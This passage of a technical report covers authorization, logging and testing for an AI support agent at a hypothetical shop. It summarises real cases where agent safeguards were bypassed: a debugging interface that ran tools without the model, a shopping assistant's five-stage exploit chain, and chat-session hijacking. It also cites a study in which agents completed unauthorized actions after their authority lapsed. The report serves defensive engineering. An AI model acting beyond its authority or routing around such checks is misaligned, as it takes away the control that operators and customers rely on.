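| Check policy, twice | 2.4 ms, or 0.03 ms cached | 4.8 ms | 0.1 ms | 4.8 ms |
| Check that the session is active | 12.1 ms | Not needed | Not needed | 12.1 ms |
| Record the transaction number | 3.2 ms | Not needed | Not needed | 3.2 ms |
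| **Total** | | **30.0 ms** | **1.1 ms** | **45.3 ms** |

Most of the delay comes from calls to the token service. AWS's token service took 46.7 ms in the same tests, and using it would raise the uncached totals to 99.2 ms for the lookup and 149.1 ms for the email change.

Customers would barely notice either delay, because the model is much slower. *AIP* reports that a live run of two agents took an average of 2,749 ms from start to finish, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. The 45.3 ms for an email change is 1.6% of that. The share grows when an agent makes many calls between model responses. Twenty lookups in a row would add 600 ms without caching, but only about 51 ms if the first one filled the cache.

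Published times for local checks vary widely. *Sovereign Execution Broker* measured 0.08 ms for the signature alone. *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (2026) reports about 5 ms for validating a token with stored keys, and 25 to 35 ms when the server must fetch them first. *Data Facts* (2026) reports 48.6 ms per request for checking a signed token at its gateway and 110.5 ms for mutual TLS with SPIFFE identities. Signature arithmetic can't explain the gap between 0.08 and 48.6 ms, so most of the extra time probably comes from the surrounding software or network. At 48.6 ms each, four checks would take 194 ms. The shop should measure its own services, keep connections open between them and store the issuer's public keys.

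Medians also hide slow responses. Ruivo (2025), in *Keycloak Performance Benchmarks*, found that 99% of responses from Keycloak, an open-source sign-in server, arrived within 47 ms under load. That limit rose to 130 ms when Ruivo added 20 ms to each network round trip between the servers. In a heavy load test by ZITADEL, another identity provider, the median was 46 ms but the slowest 5% of requests took at least 1.8 seconds. With two independent exchanges per lookup, about one lookup in ten would hit such a delay:

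1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10

### How a cache delays revocation

A cache saves time by reusing an earlier answer, which may be out of date. Like a stolen credential, an outdated answer keeps working for half the storage time on average and all of it at most, plus any network delay. *Sovereign Execution Broker* measured this with a five-second cache, and its broker began rejecting cancelled requests after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at worst.

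Delays from separate caches add up. If the token service relies on a session record that can be five seconds old, it might issue a two-minute token five seconds after Ana signs out. A gateway that reuses the token could then keep reading her orders until 125 seconds after she signed out. At five calls a second, an agent could make 625 calls in that time.

Parakhin (2026) argues in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that fast agents should have credentials that expire after a set number of uses instead of a set time. In a simulation of an agent making 100 calls per time step, a credential that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 calls after it was cancelled, while one limited to 50 uses allowed 50, however fast the agent worked. The receiving service has to keep the count, because a hijacked agent could ignore its own count. For the shop, a limit of ten lookups per token would spread the 24.2 ms of exchanges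 over ten calls, adding about 2.4 ms to each.

Sending a cancellation doesn't guarantee that it takes effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system in which two receivers each passed cancellations to four tool gateways, then cut one receiver off from its gateways. That receiver had acknowledged and stored the cancellation, but 112 of the 225 test calls went to its gateways, which carried out all of them. The researchers caused the fault deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. They recommend treating a cancellation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and no forbidden action has gone through.

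Short expiry times provide a fallback when a gateway stops receiving cancellations. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, the cached status expires after five seconds, and a broker that can't refresh it refuses every request. A gateway that did the same would stop allowing calls on its own. Credentials the broker has already issued would still work until they expire, and those from AWS last at least 15 minutes.

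### Is checking every hop too costly for low-risk reads?

A customer asking about a parcel arguably needs less protection than one changing a recovery email. That is some reason to skip the token service for parcel lookups, since calls to it take 24.2 of the 30 ms. The calls also add load and another point of failure. If each of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations involved five lookups, with two exchanges per lookup, the token service would handle 100,000 exchanges a day, or just over one a second. That is a light load, but a much larger company could reach its provider's limits. AWS began refusing token requests from the *Sovereign Execution Broker* prototype at about 240 a second.

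The objection is much weaker against local checks, which take about 1 ms across all four hops. Dropping them would save only that millisecond and reopen the routes the shop has just closed.

| Check on an order lookup | Could the shop relax it? | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A new token for every call | Yes, by reusing one for the same customer and operation for up to two minutes | Lookups may continue for about two minutes after the customer signs out |
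| A policy query for every call | Yes, by keeping an "allow" for five seconds | A withdrawn permission works for up to five seconds longer |
| Replay protection | Yes, because repeating a lookup changes nothing | Someone who can replay the call may see the order again until the token expires |
| Caller's identity | No | Any internal program could present a stolen token |
| Token's signature, audience, scope and expiry | No | Anyone could write or reuse a token |
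| Ownership of the order | No | Ben could read Ana's orders |

A stored "allow" decision must apply only to the same caller, customer, operation and record. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes another control layer for agents, adds that the decision remains valid only while the policy version and relevant state are unchanged. If the shop changes a rule or merges two accounts, it should discard the affected decisions immediately.

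The engineers also have to decide which reads are low-risk. Prices and opening hours are public and need no customer token. An order contains a home address, and as Parakhin points out, cancelling a credential doesn't remove what an agent has already read. One stale lookup may be harmless, but thousands in two minutes would be a data breach, so relaxed reads need a limit on their number. Reading a password-reset link or a recovery code gives access to the whole account, so it should get the same checks as changing a password.

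## Testing every hop and introducing the checks into a running system

The engineers can't know that the shop's checks work until they send each service a bad call and see the service refuse it. They do this on a test copy of the shop, with invented customers. They need at least two ordinary customers, because a test with one account can't show whether Ben can reach Ana's account. AppSec Labs, a security testing firm, asks clients for two accounts at the same privilege level, plus one for every role.

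### The 35 refusals

Five components receive calls when the support agent changes a recovery email: the agent runtime, the tool gateway, the token service, the account service and the mail service. The engineers send each of them a call with each of seven faults:

- no credential
- an expired credential
- a credential issued for a different audience
- a caller that isn't on the approved list
- a user with no right to the record
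- an operation outside the token's scope
- a missing approval, or one that somebody has already used.

That makes 5 × 7 = 35 refusals to confirm. Each test changes one thing in a call that works, because a call with two faults can be refused for the wrong one. For example, Ana's sign-in token has the wrong audience for the account service, but it also names no acting service, so the account service might refuse it even if the audience check were missing. The test system therefore needs its own token issuer, which can sign an otherwise valid token with the wrong audience. Production services must never trust that issuer.

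This extract has all seven tests for the account service and one for each of three other components.

| Receiver | Fault | What the tester sends | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account service | No credential | The gateway's usual call, without a token | Refused |
| Account service | Expired | A token three minutes past its expiry | Refused |
| Account service | Wrong audience | A token issued for the mail service | Refused |
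| Account service | Wrong caller | The reporting server's call, with a token that correctly names the reporting server | Refused |
| Account service | Wrong user | Ben's token with Ana's account number | Refused |
| Account service | Excess scope | A token for reading orders, used to change the email | Refused |
| Account service | Approval | No approval; then a used approval under a new transaction number | Refused both times |
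| Agent runtime | Wrong user | Ben's token with the number of Ana's chat session | CARRIED OUT |
| Token service | Excess scope | A request for a token that also permits setting a password | Refused |
| Mail service | Wrong audience | A token issued for the account service | CARRIED OUT |

The mail team was using an old copy of the shared library, which didn't check the audience. The runtime had checked that Ben was signed in but not that the session was his. AutoGPT, a platform for building agents, had the same fault as the runtime. Walker (2026), in *CVE-2026-30950 Allows Chat Session Hijacking In AutoGPT*, reported that any logged-in user could take over another user's chat session and read it. Version 0.6.51 fixed the flaw.

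The reused approval needs a new transaction number because the account service treats a repeat under the old number as a retry. The approval tests also differ at the other components:

- The runtime must refuse to resume a tool call with a confirmation that belongs to another call.
- The gateway must pass on the account service's refusal without trying another route.
- The token service must refuse a scheduler that refers to an instruction Ana has withdrawn.
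- The mail service must refuse to send a different message under a transaction number it has already used.

These seven faults are the minimum to test. The engineers also need to test the account service's check on the acting service by having the gateway present a token that names the marketing agent. They then repeat the calls behind the fourteen gaps in their inventory, using the machines involved, and put an unsigned role change in the personnel queue.

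#### Confirming that the check caused the refusal

An error message is weak evidence that the intended check refused the call. In *SudoBench*, a separate model classified 500 refusals by AI models in tests where authorization should have decided the outcome. Of these, 71.8% cited authorization, 10.0% gave an unrelated reason and 18.2% were unclear. A service can also refuse a call for an unrelated reason, such as a malformed request, so the tester should find the log entry that names the failed check. Google Cloud's traffic logs help distinguish refusals by the access policy from refusals by the application behind it, according to *Configure authorization policy advanced features*.

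The tester then reads the customer's record and the outgoing mail, since a service can make a change and return an error afterwards.

A separate test should cover authority that lapses during a call. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) studies agents whose authority lapses after they prepare an action but before they commit it. In one set of unprotected cases, agents completed 18 unauthorized actions when the authority lapsed silently, and none when they received a notice. The shop shouldn't depend on a notice reaching a model. Its engineers pause a valid call just before the account service writes the new address, cancel Ana's session, and let the call continue. The service should refuse the call, which requires checking the session at the moment of the change.

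The tests must also use the same database permissions as production. A 2025 conference talk published by AI Engineer recommends row-level security, in which the database limits which records a user can reach, but warns that an administrative role can bypass it. A test run under a restricted role therefore shows little about a live service that connects as an administrator.

#### Calls that must still work

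A service that refuses every call would pass all 35 tests, so the engineers also send each component its unmodified valid call before and after the faulty ones. They add a few cases that strict rules tend to break: the nightly personnel file, a retry after a network fault, and an order lookup that Ana repeats while the policy service is down. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, says that some resources are properly open to people who haven't signed in. The engineers therefore also confirm that a call without a token can still read the shop's prices.

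The same organisation's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* attributes most authorization problems to later releases that add or change features without anyone working out how this affects access. It recommends keeping the matrix in a file that people and programs can read, and running the tests from that file at every release. Its sample code reports calls that are wrongly allowed or refused. It also reports any unexpected response, so a crash doesn't count as a refusal.

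### Why testing through the chat page misses the fault

A tester who types into the chat page can't produce a token with the wrong audience or a call from the wrong caller, because the runtime attaches a proper token and the real gateway makes the call. The tester can produce the other five faults, for example by leaving the page open until the token expires. But each test ends at the first component that refuses the request, so the chat page can cover at most five of the 35 cases. If the model declines to write the call, the test doesn't cover any of the services behind the model.

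An ordinary interface can hide the same weakness. Wiz's *The Red Agent POV* describes a platform that charged customers to see business contact details. The server supplied those details in response to any request for them, without checking what the customer had paid for. Every test through the normal pages would still have passed, because those pages never requested the hidden details for a free account.

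Product teams have also trusted the wrong layer in agent systems. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two proprietary products they tested in 2025. One let users build tools and try them in a debugging interface, which ran a tool with the user's own arguments and without the model, so it bypassed any safeguard in the model. The other product's development team argued that a user who tagged an issue for the agent had consented to everything the agent then did.

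*We don't need to hack your AI Agent* describes how Rehme, Piontek and Marx got into a large organisation's assistant without tricking the model. A debugging setting left on in production exposed an administrator's credentials, and the administration pages required no second factor. From there they could read every conversation and find working sign-in tokens for the organisation's staff directory. The organisation has since fixed the faults.

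#### Rein Security's assessment of a shopping assistant

The security company Rein Security found a comparable chain of five weaknesses in a major retailer's shopping assistant on 12 March and told the retailer the next day, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). The retailer still hadn't fixed them 125 days later, when Rein published its findings on 16 July.

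Three of the problems concern checks that belong on the server:

| What testing revealed | Missing check |
|---|---|
| A filter judged the intent of chat messages, but was weaker on the search field | The same check for every entrance to the assistant |
| The assistant's tools could fetch content from outside | A limit on which addresses the tools may reach |
| The app's traffic exposed keys | Keeping keys on the server, where a customer's device never receives them |

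A tester who tried only the chat would have found a working filter. Rein's result depended on also testing the search field, which led to the same assistant, and then following the calls behind it. The public account is Rein's own, and it doesn't show that anyone attacked the retailer this way. But the missing checks are ordinary, and the shop can test for all three in an afternoon.

### Logging each effect back to a person

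Tests cover only the calls engineers thought of. For the rest, engineers need logs that connect every change to the person who requested it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends logging an agent's actions and their outcomes, with alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt the agent. Many systems do not fully meet this recommendation. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists limited audit logging among the weaknesses that the US National Security Agency described in the Model Context Protocol.

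Each component at the shop records the time, the calling service, the user, the operation, the record, the decision and the version of the rules it applied. If it refuses, it also names the check that failed. The runtime adds a number for each request the model writes, and the account service adds the approval number. Ana's change then leaves this trail:

| Time | Component | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
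| 10:20:05 | Agent runtime | Run 88, model request 3, for Ana: change recovery email |
| 10:20:05 | Tool gateway | Run 88, request 3, transaction 7301: allowed |
| 10:20:06 | Account service | Transaction 7301, from the gateway, for Ana: refused, sign-in too old |
| 10:21:10 | Sign-in system | Approval 5528, from Ana, by passkey |
| 10:21:14 | Agent runtime | Run 88, request 3: sent again with a new token |
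| 10:21:14 | Tool gateway | Run 88, request 3, transaction 7302: allowed |
| 10:21:15 | Account service | Transaction 7302, from the gateway, for Ana, approval 5528: changed |
| 10:21:16 | Mail service | Transaction 7302, from the account service: notices sent to old and new addresses |

One model request produced two transactions because the first attempt lacked fresh proof. Transaction numbers begin at the gateway, so only the gateway's entries link them to the model's request. Without those entries, an investigator can still show that Ana approved the change, but not that her conversation led to it. The table omits the token service's log of each exchange to save space.

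The logs should contain a token's identifier but never the token itself or the full new email address. A keyed hash of the address is enough to show whether the one in the approval matched the one in the call. The services send their entries to a separate store that they can add to but can't edit, and they keep their clocks synchronised so that the order of events is clear.

### Signs of a bypass

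With these records, a program can search for effects that don't fit the normal trail.

| Sign | Possible cause | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The support agent changed a record, but no model request matches | Somebody ran the tool without the model | A lost log entry |
| A caller is absent from the inventory | A route nobody found | A new service that its team forgot to register |
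| A record changed without a transaction number | A direct write to the database | An emergency repair by an engineer |
| Two changes share an approval, or the values differ from those approved | A reused or altered approval | A retry that a service logged twice |
| One caller gets refusals for several different reasons, then succeeds | Somebody is looking for a missing check | A faulty release, or the engineers' own tests |
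| A change names a customer who had no open session | A service invented or copied the user's identity | An instruction the customer stored earlier |

The CoreBreak flaws, which Forkast also describes, could have produced the first and fourth signs.

The first sign applies only to the support agent. A nightly job has no model request, so a search that doesn't filter by acting service would raise an alarm every night until somebody switched it off. The engineers should also plant each sign in the test system and confirm that the right person gets the alert. If an unknown caller is changing privileges, the person on duty should cut off its access first and then look for an innocent explanation.

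### Introducing the checks in stages

The shop can't turn on all the checks at once, because services that don't yet send the new proofs would stop working. It first updates the callers to send the proofs, while the receivers still accept calls without them. It then makes the receivers stricter in stages.

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record callers | Every caller has an owner and its own identity, and sends the new proofs | The team watches for a week and misses jobs that run monthly or yearly |
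| 2. Log would-be refusals | A month without an unexplained one, and all 35 faulty calls appear in the log as refusals | Logging continues indefinitely because nobody has to decide when to enforce |
| 3. Enforce on privilege-changing actions | All 35 tests pass with enforcement on, and no legitimate change has failed for two weeks | An engineer returns a service to logging during an incident and forgets it |
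| 4. Extend to other writes, then reads | The same tests pass for each new group, and delays stay within budget | The team stops after the writes and leaves bulk reads open |
| 5. Remove old keys and exceptions | Nobody has used the old key for a full business cycle, and every exception has ended | A temporary exemption becomes permanent |

Monzo, a British bank, described in 2019 how it did something similar for 1,500 services with more than 9,300 connections between them. It began with one critical service, the ledger of customers' balances. A program listed the ledger's callers from the source code, and engineers checked the list by hand. For the wider rollout, Monzo wrote rules for every service but at first only logged the traffic the rules would have blocked. The test system exposed calls the program had missed, and within a couple of days the engineers had fixed them and begun enforcing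 the rules there. In production, Monzo planned a month of alerts before blocking anything, in case a rarely used connection turned up. The rules cut the number of services each service could call from 1,500 to an average of six.

Rabobank, a Dutch bank, also learned from watching traffic first. CNCF, the foundation behind much open-source cloud software, quotes a Rabobank engineer who said that seeing all the traffic revealed things the team had missed. The bank's platform now denies connections by default, and its 400 teams declare the ones they need.

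A month is a sensible start for privileged operations but won't catch everything. If a job runs once every 90 days, a 30-day window that starts on a random day misses it two times in three:

(90 − 30) ÷ 90 ≈ 0.67

For a yearly job the figure is 92%. Istio recommends keeping a trial rule in place for longer so that more production traffic tests it. The shop can save time by asking each team which jobs it runs rarely, then running those jobs in the test system.

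#### What a clean log proves

Amazon's AgentCore has a log-only setting for gateway rules, which counts the requests a new policy would have decided differently. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* treats a sustained zero as the signal to enforce the policy. A zero count indicates that the policy won't disrupt current traffic, but not that it would stop an attack. For example, if a rule against changing recovery emails contains a misspelled operation name, it never matches a request, so its count is also zero. The second stage therefore requires the 35 faulty calls to be logged as requests the policy would have refused.

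AWS has one switch for each policy and another for the whole set. While the whole set is in log-only mode, no policy blocks anything, even if it is marked active. A reviewer who reads only the list of policies could easily conclude that the gateway is enforcing them. In production, the shop should use a test account to send a call that should be blocked every few minutes, and raise an alarm if the call succeeds.

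#### Privileges first

ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partners, takes the opposite order. ASD summarises it as deploying agents incrementally and limiting them to low-risk tasks. The two orders are compatible because an agent should gain its least dangerous powers first, while a system that already has dangerous powers should protect those first. The shop could also withdraw the recovery-email tool from its agent until the third stage is complete. That wouldn't close the other routes to the account service, but customers would lose little by going to staff for a few weeks.

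Privilege changes are also easier to start with because they have few legitimate callers. Reads have many callers and much more traffic, so a wrong rule there disrupts more of the shop.

#### Exceptions and rollbacks

Every exception should name one caller, one operation, an owner and an end date. The service itself must refuse the call after that date, because a calendar reminder won't end the exception. To retire an old key, the engineers disable it, wait to see whether anything breaks, and delete it if nothing does. If they leave it active, its holder can bypass all the new checks.

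Rolling back a service can also undo the work. Monzo first kept each list of permitted callers with the service that received the calls, and found that rolling back the service could also restore an older list and cut off newer callers. For the shop, an older list could also bring back a caller that the engineers had removed. Monzo moved each permission into the calling service's code but let the owners of critical services review it. The shop should adopt that review and rerun the refusal tests after every rollback.

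### The evidence a reviewer should demand

The reviewer should be someone who didn't build the checks, and should ask for evidence from the version now in production:

1. **The 35 results,** each with the log entry that names the failed check and proof that no record changed. AppSec Labs reports any part of a matrix that it couldn't test as untested, and the shop should do the same.
2. **The valid calls,** with results from the same run.
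3. **The inventory,** with a date, an owner for every route and a refused call for each of the fourteen former gaps.
4. **Two traces.** The reviewer picks a recent recovery-email change from the database, and the engineers trace it back to the customer, the model's request, each decision and the approval. The reviewer then picks a refused request, and the engineers show that it had no effect.
5. **The live settings** of every service and gateway, including any switch that overrides the others. No rule that protects a privilege change may still be in log-only mode.
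6. **The exceptions and old keys.** Each remaining exception has an end date, none covers a privilege change, and a call with each retired key fails.
7. **A failure drill** in which the engineers stop the policy service and then the token service. Privilege changes must fail both times, and resume once the service returns.
8. **An alert drill** in which the reviewer plants a sign of a bypass without warning the person on duty.
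9. **A list of remaining risks,** with an owner for each. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls authentication, authorization and input validation necessary but warns that agents introduce risks that established defences don't adequately address. Permitted calls that combine into a forbidden result belong on this list, along with the limits and delays that the shop uses against them.

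The reviewer shouldn't accept a transcript of the agent declining, a month of clean logs or a vendor's certificate in place of any of these. If a privilege-changing operation fails a refusal test or hasn't been tested, the shop should keep it switched off for the agent and block any other unverified routes to it until the test passes.
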